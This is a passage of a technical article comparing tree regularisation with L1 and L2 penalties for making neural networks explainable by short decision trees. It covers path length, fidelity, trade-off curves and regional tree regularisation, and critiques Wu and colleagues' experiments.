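# Comparing how simple and faithful a model's explanations are under different regularisation schemes

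## How simplicity and faithfulness are measured

Regularisation means adding a penalty or constraint to a model's training to favour some kinds of solution over others. Engineers mostly use it to keep a neural network from fitting noise in its training data. A smaller body of research uses it to train networks whose predictions people can explain in a few steps. This approach relies on the fact that deep networks often have many solutions of similar accuracy. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, reason that some of these solutions may be easier to interpret than others.

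Comparing the explanations of two networks that predict equally well requires a definition of simplicity and a way to check whether each explanation is true of the network it describes.

### The L1 and L2 penalties

A neural network computes its predictions from its inputs by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions fall from the true labels. Regularisation adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

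$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{loss}(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + \lambda \, \Psi(W)$$

Here $y_n$ is the true label of the $n$-th training example, $\hat{y}_n$ is the network's prediction for it, $W$ stands for all the weights, $\Psi(W)$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is the penalty strength. At $\lambda = 0$ only prediction error counts. As $\lambda$ rises, a given reduction in the penalty can outweigh a larger increase in error.

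The two most common penalties depend only on the size of the weights. The L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, $\sum_i |w_i|$, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, $\sum_i w_i^2$. In a network with just two weights, the settings (2, 0) and (1, 1) both have an L1 penalty of 2, but their L2 penalties are 4 and 2, so L2 is lower when the weight is spread over both connections. L1 also pushes a weight towards zero with the same strength however small the weight already is, so many weights end at or very near zero, which effectively removes those connections. The push from L2 weakens as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small weights but few at zero.

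Neither formula refers to an explanation, but researchers have long hoped that smaller weights would make networks easier to read. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) applied a gentle decay to every weight during training, a method closely related to the L2 penalty, because Geoffrey Hinton had suggested that it improves interpretability. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that such penalties sometimes have this effect but point out that nothing guarantees it. A network can lose half its connections and still have a boundary between "yes" and "no" predictions that takes hundreds of tests to describe. Wu, Hughes and colleagues propose tree regularisation, which penalises the size of the explanation directly.

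### Explanation trees

Comparing the explanations of two networks requires a common form, and much of this research uses the decision tree. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the input, such as whether a patient's breathing rate exceeds some threshold. The reader starts at the first test, called the root, and follows the branch for each answer until reaching a leaf, which gives the prediction.

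Trees are attractive because a person can work through a small one by hand. This property is usually called simulatability. Wu and colleagues use the definition from Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), under which someone with the input and the model's parameters can go through every calculation in reasonable time and arrive at the prediction. Even a network with a few dozen units has too many connections for that. A list of the features that mattered most doesn't meet the standard either, since it gives no procedure for turning those features into an output.

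An explanation tree is a decision tree that learns from a network's predictions instead of the true labels. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented the best-known early method, an algorithm called Trepan. Trepan grows a tree by querying the trained network as an oracle, meaning that the network returns a class for any input.

In ordinary tree learning, every test divides the remaining examples, so the tests near the bottom are chosen using only a handful of them. Trepan solves this problem by generating extra inputs and querying the network on them. For a given position in the tree, it draws random feature values that satisfy all the tests above that position, modelling each feature's frequencies on the training data, and records the network's answer for each input. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik had Trepan consider at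 least 1,000 inputs, real and generated combined, before choosing any test.

Trepan also scores each unfinished node to decide where to grow the tree next. The score is the share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree disagrees with the network, and the node with the highest score gets the next test. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with disagreement on 10% of them, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with disagreement on 50% of them, scores 0.05 and is therefore chosen first. Growth stops when each remaining node almost certainly holds a single class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which the experiments set at 15 tests.

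Later work on regularisation mostly uses a simpler procedure, without generated inputs. Researchers run the trained network on a set of inputs, round each output to a class and give the inputs and predicted classes to a standard tree-learning program. The program picks the test that best separates the predicted classes, then does the same within each branch. The researchers then prune the tree using separate validation data.

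Tree size depends on the settings of that program as well as on the network. Wu and colleagues required at least five training examples in every leaf, and they report that tuning such settings was important for getting useful trees. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, set the minimum at 5 for their smallest dataset and 250 for their largest. A higher minimum tends to give a smaller tree for the same network, so a comparison of penalties is meaningful only if the fitting procedure stays the same.

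### Counting the size of a tree

The simplest measure is node count, the number of tests in the tree (some authors add the leaves). Depth is the largest number of tests on any route from root to leaf. Average path length is the mean number of tests that the tree applies to an input, over a stated dataset:

$$\text{average path length} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(x_n)$$

where $\ell(x_n)$ is the number of tests on the route that input $x_n$ takes.

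The three can disagree. Imagine two trees, each with three tests and four leaves. The first is balanced: every input meets the root test and then one more, so its average path length is 2. The second is a chain. Its first test sends 60% of inputs straight to a leaf, its second test does the same for another 30%, and its third divides the last 10% between the two remaining leaves. Its average path length is

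$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.5.$$

Node count ties the two trees at three. Path length favours the chain, and depth favours the balanced tree, by 2 to 3.

Wu and colleagues chose average path length because it counts the steps a person needs to follow for a typical prediction. They argue that node count might penalise an accurate tree that handles most cases quickly and uses complex logic only for a few outliers. However, path length depends on the data as well as the tree, so it is hard to use unless the dataset is named. For example, if only 10% of inputs left the chain after one test, 30% after two and 60% after three, its average path length would be 2.5, and the balanced tree would have the shorter average.

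Path length can be counted with or without the leaf at the end. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the expected number of yes-or-no decisions, which leaves out the leaf. Including the leaf adds one to each count, giving 3 and 2.5 for the two trees above. The trees stay in the same order, but the ratio between them changes, so figures from the two conventions cannot safely be compared.

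All these measures treat every test as equally hard to apply, which is not always reasonable. Trepan's tests can be compound, of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold". Craven and Shavlik therefore counted size both in tests and in symbols, with a compound test on three conditions counting as three symbols. On a heart-disease dataset, Trepan's trees had fewer tests but more symbols than those of C4.5, a standard program that learned from the true labels. Trepan's trees averaged 11.8 tests and 20.8 symbols, while C4.5's averaged 17.5 of each.

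Size is a proxy for comprehensibility. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, calls measuring comprehensibility problematic and assumes that, other things being equal, a simpler description is better. But one of the trees that Schaaf and colleagues extracted classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous with a single test, whether the mushroom has no odour. They judged this tree, which has a path length of 1, less informative about the network than a tree with a path length of 6.1.

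### Fidelity

A short tree is of little use if it describes some other function than the network's. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the tree and the network give the same prediction:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{tree}(x) = \text{network}(x)\right]$$

$T$ is the test set, $|T|$ is the number of inputs in it, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the two predictions match and 0 when they differ.

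Later papers usually credit this definition to Craven and Shavlik's work on Trepan, but Towell and Shavlik had already used the word in 1993 for the ability of extracted rules to mimic a network. They reported 93% and 99% agreement on two DNA-classification tasks for their preferred method, measured on the networks' training examples. Craven and Shavlik measured agreement on test examples instead. Craven's reasons are that the extraction algorithm has not seen these examples, so the estimate is unbiased, and that they come from the real distribution of cases, so agreement on common inputs counts for more than agreement on rare ones.

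Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the tree's prediction matches the network's, whereas accuracy is the share on which a prediction matches the true label. Suppose a network and a tree are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task. If they err on the same inputs, fidelity is 100%. If they err on entirely different inputs, they disagree on 20% of the test set and fidelity is 80%. Fidelity therefore can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone. A tree with perfect fidelity to a network that is right 70% of the time will also be right 70% of the time. This is the intended result, since the tree is meant to reproduce the network's predictions, including the wrong ones.

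Craven and Shavlik measured how often Trepan trees agreed with the networks they were extracted from and with the true labels. On the heart-disease data, the trees matched the networks on 94.1% of test cases and the true labels on 81.8%. The networks classified 84.5% of cases correctly, and C4.5 classified 71.0%. On a second task, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene), the trees matched the true labels on 87.6% of cases but the networks on only 85.7%.

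Whether to measure a tree's fidelity or its accuracy depends on the tree's purpose. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls the conflict between the two a fidelity–accuracy dilemma, and argues that an evaluation should leave out fidelity when the network is only a means to finding good rules about the data, and leave out the rules' accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. Comparisons of regularisation schemes aim to understand the network.

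Fidelity is also only one part of faithfulness, the wider property that an explanation reflects what the network computes. It compares the explanation's outputs with the network's but does not test how the network reached them. Researchers need other tests for explanations that are not trees.

### Reading a trade-off curve

A single trained network gives only one accuracy and one tree size, so researchers compare penalties by training many networks under each one, at different strengths, and plotting every network as a point. The points for one penalty form its trade-off curve. The horizontal axis is usually average path length. The vertical axis is often AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

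If a penalty works as intended, raising $\lambda$ moves the points left, towards shorter trees, and eventually down, as the network loses accuracy. The best position is the upper left. One can compare penalties by their AUC at a fixed path length, such as 10, or by their path length at a fixed AUC, such as 0.85. If the curves cross, the better penalty depends on how long a tree the user will accept.

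Comparing two penalties at the same strength $\lambda$ is almost uninformative because they are in different units. Wu and colleagues used strengths in the thousands for a penalty on path length, while Schaaf and colleagues searched between 0.001 and 0.1 for L1. Both groups also plot ordinary decision trees trained on the true labels. If such a tree is as accurate as the network at the same path length, there is little reason to train the network.

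These plots show the network's AUC and the tree's path length. Neither measures whether the tree agrees with the network, so fidelity has to be reported alongside them. Accuracy and path length are just as necessary. A network that gives the same answer to every input has an explanation tree with no tests and perfect fidelity, and only its accuracy shows that it is useless. A very large tree may follow a complicated network closely but be too large for anyone to work through, which the path length helps to show.

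Misleading comparisons are hardest to spot when fidelity is not reported. Suppose two networks both reach an AUC of 0.85. The first has a tree with path length 6 and fidelity 0.95, and the second has a tree with path length 4 and fidelity 0.80. Without the fidelities, the second network looks simpler, but its tree disagrees with it on one prediction in five, and raising the tree's fidelity to 0.95 might take a path length of 12.

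## Tree regularisation against L1 and L2 penalties

Tree regularisation adds the length of the explanation tree to the training loss. Wu and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2018, with experiments on synthetic data, medical records and speech, and added image classification in a longer journal version in 2021. They report that tree-regularised networks predict better than networks trained with L1 or L2 penalties when their explanation trees are equally short. Some of the gains are large, but the plots behind them compare networks by tree length, which tree regularisation trains networks to reduce.

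### Training a network on the length of its tree

The penalty $\Omega(W)$ is the average length of the path that a reference set of training inputs takes through the explanation tree for a network with weights $W$. To compute it, Wu and colleagues fit a tree to the network's rounded predictions and then prune it from the leaves up to the root, removing a node only if that lowers the squared error on validation data. The paper's sample code sets a minimum leaf size of five examples, but the experiments used 25 for the synthetic sequences, 1,000 for the medical records and 5,000 for speech.

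Wu and colleagues chose path length over node count because it only lightly penalises long branches that few inputs reach. This also lets a network apply complicated rules to a rare group of patients while adding almost nothing to the penalty, which is one reason they later developed a version with a separate tree for each region of the data.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, uses the rate at which the penalty changes with each weight. Path length provides no useful rate, because a tiny change in the weights usually flips none of the rounded predictions and so leaves the tree the same. A slightly larger change may flip a few predictions and produce a different tree, making the path length jump.

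Wu and colleagues get around this with a path-length estimator, a small second network. It takes all the weights of the main network as its input and outputs an estimate $\hat{\Omega}(W)$ of the path length. They fit it by minimising

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \left(\Omega(W_j) - \hat{\Omega}(W_j; \xi)\right)^2 + \epsilon \lVert \xi \rVert_2^2$$

where $\xi$ stands for the estimator's own weights, $W_j$ is one complete set of weights for the main network, $\Omega(W_j)$ is the true path length for that set, and the last term is a weak L2 penalty on the estimator. Each training example for the estimator is therefore a whole network paired with the length of its tree. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so the main network can descend the gradient of its prediction loss plus $\lambda\hat{\Omega}(W)$. In the medical and speech experiments, Wu and colleagues refitted the estimator every 25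 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

The estimator typically had only 100 examples to learn from, while the largest sepsis network had 41,400 weights. With so few examples, it can hardly learn the path length of arbitrary networks, and can at best be accurate near the weights that training is currently passing through. Wu and colleagues added examples from randomly drawn weights and from separate training runs without a penalty, and discarded those from early epochs because they no longer resembled the current network. The estimator also had to stay small. With 25 hidden units it followed the true path length well, but with 100 it overfitted and its accuracy soon decayed.

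Errors in the estimator can harm training but don't affect the scoring, because the trade-off curves use the true path length. The method also trains more slowly. Wu and colleagues report that it takes less than twice as long as L2, which holds for speech (3,977 seconds per epoch against 2,116) but not for sepsis, where their table gives 2,015 seconds against 822, about 2.5 times as long. These times include refitting the estimator, so the average over a whole run is lower. Schaaf and colleagues measured run times again in their replication, which a later section covers.

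### Three boundaries for one parabola

The simplest experiment has two input features, so a plot can show the whole boundary between positive and negative predictions. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 random points from the unit square (the appendix gives 200) and labelled a point positive if it lay above the parabola $y = 5(x - 0.5)^2 + 0.4$. They then flipped the labels of 10% of the points in a band around the curve and held out 30% of the data for testing. The network had hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, far more than the task needs, so that it would fit the flipped labels unless a penalty prevented it.

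At path lengths below about 5, the tree-regularised networks had higher AUC than those trained with L1 or L2. Strong L1 and L2 penalties reduced the boundary to a nearly straight line, which fits a parabola badly. At moderate strengths, the L2 boundaries were rounded and the L1 boundaries had sharper corners. Only tree regularisation produced boundaries parallel to the axes.

The direction of a boundary explains much of this. A unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$, and the ratio of the two weights sets the slope of the line along which the sum is constant. Weights of (1, 0) give a vertical line and weights of (0.71, 0.71) give a diagonal one. The L2 penalty is the same for both, since the squares add up to 1 in each case. The L1 penalty is 1 for the vertical line and 1.41 for the diagonal, so it mildly favours units that use a single feature. But later layers can add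 a unit that depends on $x$ to one that depends on $y$ and produce a boundary with any slope. The corners and curves probably come from the number of units that stay active. L1 leaves few active units, so the boundary has few pieces, while L2 leaves many weak ones whose contributions blend.

Tree regularisation penalises sloped boundaries more than vertical or horizontal ones. A network can represent the diagonal boundary $y = x$ with one unit, but a decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it must approximate the diagonal with steps. If the tree divides the square into eight equal columns, it needs three tests to find the right column and a fourth to compare $y$ with a threshold, and it still disagrees with the network on 1/32 of the square (about 3%). Halving that disagreement takes one more test. A single test reproduces a vertical boundary exactly. Reducing path length therefore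 pushes a network towards vertical and horizontal boundaries. These suit the parabola fairly well, since two tests on $x$ and one on $y$ enclose most of the region above the curve in a rough box.

### The cost of a hard edge

Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, gives a theoretical reason to doubt that an L2 penalty would find the box too, even though a box seems a simple shape. Kumar studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. He measures a function's simplicity by its Radon total variation, which corresponds to half the smallest sum of squared weights among all such networks that represent the function. This is close to the L2 penalty for that function.

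With one input feature, and a function that is flat at both ends, the measure equals the total change in slope:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |f''(x)| \, dx$$

If a ramp climbs from 0 to 1 over a width $\varepsilon$, its slope goes from 0 to $1/\varepsilon$ and back to 0, so the total change in slope is $2/\varepsilon$. The penalty is therefore 20 for a ramp of width 0.1 and 200 for one of width 0.01. A test in a decision tree jumps from 0 to 1 with no width, so its penalty is infinite.

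Kumar proves that the cost is also infinite with more features, for trees whose "yes" region is made up of bounded boxes. If the tree tests two or more features, softening its edges by replacing each test with a ramp or an S-shaped curve generally leaves the cost infinite. Blurring the whole function with a Gaussian makes the cost finite, but Kumar's upper bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features. He concludes that a network with one hidden layer and a limited cost can't approximate a hard-edged tree to arbitrary accuracy.

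This result concerns the network's score, the number it outputs before rounding, but an explanation tree copies the rounded prediction. Kumar constructs a score that equals 1 everywhere inside a box and falls smoothly outside it. If only a score of 1 counts as "yes", the predictions match the box exactly and the L2 penalty is finite, so an L2 penalty doesn't rule out box-shaped boundaries. However, because the threshold is the maximum score, the slightest dip inside the box would turn a "yes" into a "no", and a trained network is unlikely to be that precise.

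Kumar also trained networks to recognise a box in five dimensions. As he widened the hidden layer from 8 units to 256, the fit improved and half the sum of squared weights rose from 24 to 375. This is consistent with an L2 penalty discouraging networks from learning boxes, although the wider networks also had more weights. Kumar's theorems don't cover the networks Wu and colleagues used, which were either recurrent or had three hidden layers. His work offers a partial explanation of the rounded L2 boundaries and is less relevant to L1.

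### Sequences, patients and speech

Most of the 2018 experiments use recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a summary of earlier steps. Wu and colleagues chose a common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) network.

The synthetic task has 100 sequences of 50 steps, with 14 yes-or-no features at each step. Two unrelated hidden Markov models generate the features. Such a model moves at random between states that an observer can't see, and each state turns features on with its own probabilities. The signal model produces the first seven features, and the noise model produces the other seven. The correct label is positive when the signal model is in its first state and the first feature is on.

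Tree-regularised GRUs reached an AUC near 0.9 at a path length of 10, while those with L1 or L2 penalties needed path lengths above 25 to do the same. The appendix shows that AUC falls quickly at high tree-penalty strengths. With 20 hidden units, a strength of 7,000 gave an AUC of 0.94 at a path length of 22.5, a strength of 9,000 gave 0.91 at 9.1, and a strength of 10,000 gave 0.83 at 3.4.

One of the extracted trees has just three tests and predicts a positive when the first and fourth features are on and the fifth is off. Wu and colleagues regard this as consistent with the true rule, because the first signal state can turn on the fourth feature but never the fifth. But the fourth feature is on only half the time in that state, so the tree misses about half of the true positives.

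The three real datasets cover:

- **Sepsis:** 11,786 intensive-care patients with 35 measurements an hour. The five outcomes include death in hospital and the need for mechanical ventilation.
- **HIV:** 53,236 patients with 40 features per visit. The outcomes include a dangerously low count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) and poor adherence to medication.
- **Speech:** 6,303 recorded sentences with 26 acoustic features per step. The task is to pick out stop consonants such as "b" and "g".

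Wu and colleagues report these differences between tree regularisation and the two weight penalties:

| Task | Path lengths compared | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2 to 10 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| HIV, low CD4 count | 10 to 15 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| HIV, poor adherence | 19 to 25 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Speech | 20 to 30 | 0.05 to 0.1 |

An AUC gain of 0.1 means ten more correctly ranked pairs in every hundred. A difference of 0.03 could be noise. For each dataset, Wu and colleagues used the same random seed to initialise the networks at every regularisation strength, and they give no error ranges for AUC. The sepsis test set also has only 294 patients. Chance is a less likely explanation for gains of 0.1 on several unrelated tasks.

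Elastic net, which adds the L1 and L2 penalties together, followed a trend that was not visibly different from that of either penalty alone, though the paper does not include these results. Decision trees trained directly on the true labels usually performed worse than the tree-regularised networks at short path lengths.

The appendix adds a stronger baseline, logistic regression, which gives each feature one weight and adds up the results. On sepsis, the tree-regularised network at a strength of 5,000 had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.68, with path lengths that summed to 26 over the five outcomes. Logistic regression had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.82, with path lengths that summed to 32. At a strength of 2,000 the network had higher AUCs than logistic regression on all five outcomes, by 0.01 to 0.03, but its path lengths summed to 48. The network did better on HIV, where at a strength of 5,000 it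 beat logistic regression on three of the four outcomes listed, with path lengths that summed to 24 against 39. Tree regularisation therefore has a clearer advantage over other ways of training a deep network than over logistic regression, a simple model that many clinicians can already read.

The reported path lengths are puzzling. The synthetic task has 14 yes-or-no features, and testing the same one twice on a single route adds no information, so the average shouldn't exceed 14. Yet the paper gives figures above 25 for L1 and L2 and 29.4 for the standalone tree. The sepsis figures are also inconsistent. The paper publishes trees for four of the five outcomes at a strength of 2,000. Based on the number of inputs reaching each node, these trees apply between 1.2 and 3.1 tests to an average input, or 8.4 for the four together. The appendix lists 48.2 for all five at the same strength and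 network size, which would leave about 40 tests for the remaining outcome. Neither version of the paper explains these gaps. If Wu and colleagues measured every penalty the same way, the order of the curves may still be right, but "10 against 25" shouldn't be read as the number of steps a person would take.

The path length reported for a hybrid model may cover only part of the model. Wu and colleagues let a hidden Markov model make a first prediction and trained a GRU to correct it, but they penalised and measured only the GRU. On mechanical ventilation, the hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 at a path length of 28, while a GRU alone needed 60. These path lengths match the appendix's sums over all five outcomes. On speech, the hybrid still had an AUC of 0.91 at a path length of 0. The GRU's tree then has no tests left, but reproducing the prediction by hand would still mean working through a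 hidden Markov model with 50 states.

For the 2021 version, Wu and colleagues used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (items of clothing). Because a tree that tests single pixels would mean little to a person, they divided each image into boxes of several sizes and gave the tree the average brightness of each box. The network still received the raw pixels. Tree-regularised networks were the most accurate at short and medium path lengths. L1 and L2 had little effect until they were so strong that the network was only guessing. However, the experiment used the same ten strengths for every penalty, from 0 to 1, with each non-zero value two to five times the one before, so it could have missed a useful range for L1 or L2 between two of these values.

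### How closely the trees match the networks

Wu and colleagues report fidelity for twelve prediction tasks. It ranges from 0.81 for in-hospital death among sepsis patients to 0.93 for three of the other medical outcomes, with 0.88 on the synthetic task and 0.85 on speech. They conclude that the trees will be trustworthy in most cases.

These fidelity scores come from different networks than those in the main plots. For the real tasks, the fidelity table uses GRUs with 50 hidden units, while the plots use 100 for sepsis and 75 for HIV and speech. The table also omits the penalty strength, so readers can't match its scores to points on the trade-off curves. Some of the agreement may be due to chance, which matters most when a network produces the same output for nearly all inputs.

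Part of the disagreement probably arises because the published trees classify each time step from that step's features alone, whereas a GRU also uses the steps before it. If two patients have identical readings this hour but different histories, the network can give them different predictions, but a tree of any size must give them the same one.

Low fidelity also complicates the medical evidence. Wu and colleagues showed sepsis trees to a clinical expert, who said they helped him understand what the models might be doing and decide whether to trust them. He found the ventilation tree sensible because it tests measures of breathing, such as respiration rate and blood oxygen. The tree for death in hospital was stranger because it predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others with organ failure. This led to hypotheses about variables missing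 from the data. But the tree's fidelity for this outcome was 0.81, so the strange predictions may come from the tree and not from the network.

A useful explanation should also not change each time someone retrains the network. Wu and colleagues trained ten tree-regularised networks on the synthetic task, each starting from different random weights, and seven gave trees with exactly the same structure. (The main text gives the penalty strength as 7,000 and the appendix as 1,000.) With a very weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. On the sepsis data, they report that repeated runs under a strong penalty gave nearly identical trees.

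Wu and colleagues describe the other three synthetic trees as closely related to the common one, and the drawings in the 2021 version support this for two of them. The third starts from a different feature, and two of its four tests use noise features, which are unrelated to the label. One run in ten therefore produced a network with a different and worse explanation. They don't report the same test for L1 or L2, so it is unclear whether the stability comes from tree regularisation or whether any strong penalty would produce it.

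### Scoring a method on its own training objective

Tree regularisation trains a network to have a short average path length, which is also the horizontal axis of every trade-off plot. L1 and L2 penalties train it to have small weights, so it would be surprising if they did better than tree regularisation on average path length. Wu and colleagues remark in the 2021 version only that they "coincidentally" use the same measure for evaluation.

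This is no problem for some purposes. If a hospital wants a network with a short explanation tree, it is sensible to train for one directly. The experiments show that this works, which was far from certain given that the training signal comes from an estimator with 100 examples. They give much weaker support to the broader claim that tree-regularised networks are simpler. If the horizontal axis showed the number of connections left in the network, L1 would probably do best, but that result would be equally uninformative because the L1 penalty drives weights to zero.

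The penalty also contains no term for fidelity, so a network can shorten its tree either by making simpler predictions or by keeping complexity that the tree can't represent. For example, a sepsis network might apply an intricate rule to 800 of its roughly 100,000 hours of patient data. Every leaf must hold at least 1,000 hours, so no leaf can isolate that group. The tree groups those hours with others, so the path length, and therefore the penalty, barely changes, and fidelity drops by less than one percentage point. Several dozen such groups could make the network complicated while its tree stayed short. There is no evidence that the trained networks do this, but the published results can't rule it out. A better test would fix fidelity at, say, 0.95 for every network and compare the path lengths needed to reach it, preferably with a tree-fitting program that wasn't used in training.

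The vertical axis has a problem of its own, because it shows the network's AUC. Someone who works through the tree by hand gets the tree's prediction, and its accuracy may be quite different. On a yes-or-no task, if a network is right on a share $a$ of inputs and its tree has fidelity $f$, then

$$a - (1 - f) \;\le\; \text{accuracy of the tree} \;\le\; a + (1 - f).$$

If the network is right 80% of the time and the tree's fidelity to it is 0.81, the tree could be right anywhere between 61% and 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues don't report how accurate their trees are.

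This matters most when comparing regularised networks with standalone decision trees. The plot shows a standalone tree's own accuracy and length, but it pairs a regularised network's accuracy with the length of its explanation tree. A fairer comparison would score the explanation tree on the true labels and compare it with the standalone tree. The explanation tree might well do better, as Trepan's trees did against C4.5 on the heart-disease data. The experiments on tree regularisation don't settle whether it does, which a clinic would need to know if it planned to use only the tree.

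Fidelity is not reported for the L1 and L2 networks, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Curved boundaries are hard for a tree to follow, so the trees for these networks may be less faithful at a given length. In that case, the plots understate the advantage of tree regularisation. But a strong L1 or L2 penalty can also produce a network that gives nearly every input the same output, which even a very short tree can match.

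In the 2021 version, Wu and colleagues respond to the complaint that their fidelity scores fall short of 1. They argue that a fidelity of 1 is in some sense undesirable, because they hope the network will go beyond the tree on examples that a small tree handles badly. This is partly right. If a network always agreed with its tree, one could use the tree instead. Any advantage in accuracy has to come from the inputs on which the two disagree.

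But those are also the inputs that the tree doesn't explain, and they make up 19% of the test examples for death in hospital. By running both models, a clinician can find out which predictions lack an explanation, but not why the network made them. If the reply is correct, these are mostly difficult cases, where a clinician has the most reason to want an explanation. The reply also assumes that the network is right more often than the tree when they disagree. The data could settle this, but neither version of the paper reports the figure. The 2021 version does concede that in a complex domain there may be no single tree that is both small enough to follow by hand and faithful to the network.

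## One tree for each region of the data

Several trees might be both small and faithful where no single tree is. In regional tree regularisation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2019, domain experts divide the inputs into regions before training. Intensive-care doctors, for instance, already think differently about surgical and cardiac patients. The penalty favours networks with a short explanation tree in every region. With only one region, the method is the same as the tree regularisation in the previous section, which Wu and colleagues now call global.

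Wu and colleagues report that the regional version performs better and learns "a much simpler decision function than any other regularizer". How well the results support this claim depends on how one measures path length when some networks have one tree and others have five.

### Combining the path lengths of several regions

Let $\Omega_r(W)$ be the average path length of the explanation tree for region $r$. The obvious penalty is the sum over regions, $\sum_r \Omega_r(W)$. Wu and colleagues describe this as equivalent to penalising one global tree that branches by region first. (That is exact only if the regions are equally large, because a global average gives more weight to larger regions.)

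The sum gives a test removed from a simple region the same weight as one removed from a complicated region, which can leave the complicated region unsimplified. Suppose region A has a path length of 1 and region B a path length of 8. Shortening A's tree to 0, so that every input in A gets the same answer, would add 0.10 to the prediction loss. Shortening B's tree to 7 would add 0.15. At a penalty strength of 0.12, either change lowers the penalty term by 0.12, so shortening A's tree reduces the total loss and shortening B's increases it. A therefore ends up with a trivial rule while B stays as complex as before. In a two-region demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained two networks with the sum, from different starting weights, and in each network one region collapsed to a single answer.

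To fix this, Wu and colleagues penalise only the longest regional path length, $\max_r \Omega_r(W)$. In the example, flattening A leaves the maximum at 8, so it lowers accuracy without reducing the penalty. Raising the strength to 0.2 makes it worthwhile to shorten B, and A still keeps its rule. They call this penalty an L0 norm, which is confusing because the L0 norm usually means the number of non-zero entries in a list, and the largest entry is the L-infinity norm.

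The maximum is hard to train with because it acts on only one region at a time. Wu and colleagues found that training was slow and often got stuck alternating between two regions, shortening the tree in one while the tree in the other grew. Softmax, the usual smooth substitute for a maximum, gives some weight to every region and so brings back the collapse.

They settled on SparseMax, a function that turns the regional path lengths into weights adding up to 1:

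$$p_r = \max(\Omega_r - \tau,\ 0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_r p_r = 1$$

For path lengths of 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0, $\tau$ is 2.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Regularisation therefore acts on the two complicated regions together and not on the simple one. Since no weight can exceed 1, $\tau$ is never more than 1 below the longest path length, so only regions whose path lengths are within one test of the longest get any weight. For path lengths of 8 and 1, SparseMax puts all the weight on the first region, just as the maximum does. All the results that Wu and colleagues label "L0" use SparseMax.

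### One network, several path lengths

Each region needs its own path-length estimator. Wu and colleagues had difficulty keeping these estimators accurate, partly because a network's weights alone don't determine its path length. Many different trees can describe the same network, and their average path lengths can differ even when their predictions are identical.

One cause is random feature sampling. To save time, many tree-fitting programs consider only a random subset of the features at each test. For example, a network might answer "yes" only when features A and B are both on, where A is on for 10% of inputs and B, independently, for 90%. A tree can reproduce this network perfectly by testing either feature first. If it tests A first, it finishes with 90% of inputs after one test, so its average path length is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$. If the random subset at the root excludes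 A, the tree tests B first and the average is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.9$.

Redundant subtrees also change the measured path length. A program can add a test whose two branches lead to the same answer. If half the inputs reach that test, the average path length rises by 0.5 and no prediction changes.

Wu and colleagues deal with the first problem by fixing the random seed, so that the program samples the same features every time. They deal with the second by pruning any subtree that makes no difference on held-out data. Pruning can still leave more than one possible tree for a network, although they suggest it leaves only one. In the example with A and B, neither tree contains a redundant test, so pruning leaves both unchanged.

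They also gave the estimators more examples. Besides the network's recent weights, they used random weighted averages of those weights, and computed the true path length for each. Their table gives the squared error of the estimates over 500 epochs:

| Condition | Mean squared error | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random tree fitting | 0.116 | 1.731 |
| Fixed seed | 0.024 | 0.371 |
| Without the extra weight samples | 0.069 | 0.987 |
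| With the extra weight samples | 0.015 | 0.298 |

After taking square roots, fixing the seed reduces the typical error from about 0.34 of a test to 0.15, and the worst error from 1.3 tests to 0.6. In training on a synthetic problem with 25 regions, leaving out the extra samples gave the same result as having no penalty, and leaving out pruning and the fixed seed produced oddly shaped boundaries. The extra estimators also take time. On the sepsis data, each refit took about 40 seconds for five regional estimators and 21 for one global estimator. An epoch of training with an L2 penalty took 2.4 seconds.

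A fixed seed makes the measurement repeatable but not more accurate. The published path length comes from one of several possible trees, and another seed could reverse the ranking of two networks with similar path lengths. Wu and colleagues don't report how much path length varies between seeds for a trained network. A careful comparison would fit perhaps twenty trees to each network with different seeds and report the range of path lengths.

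### Rescoring every network by region

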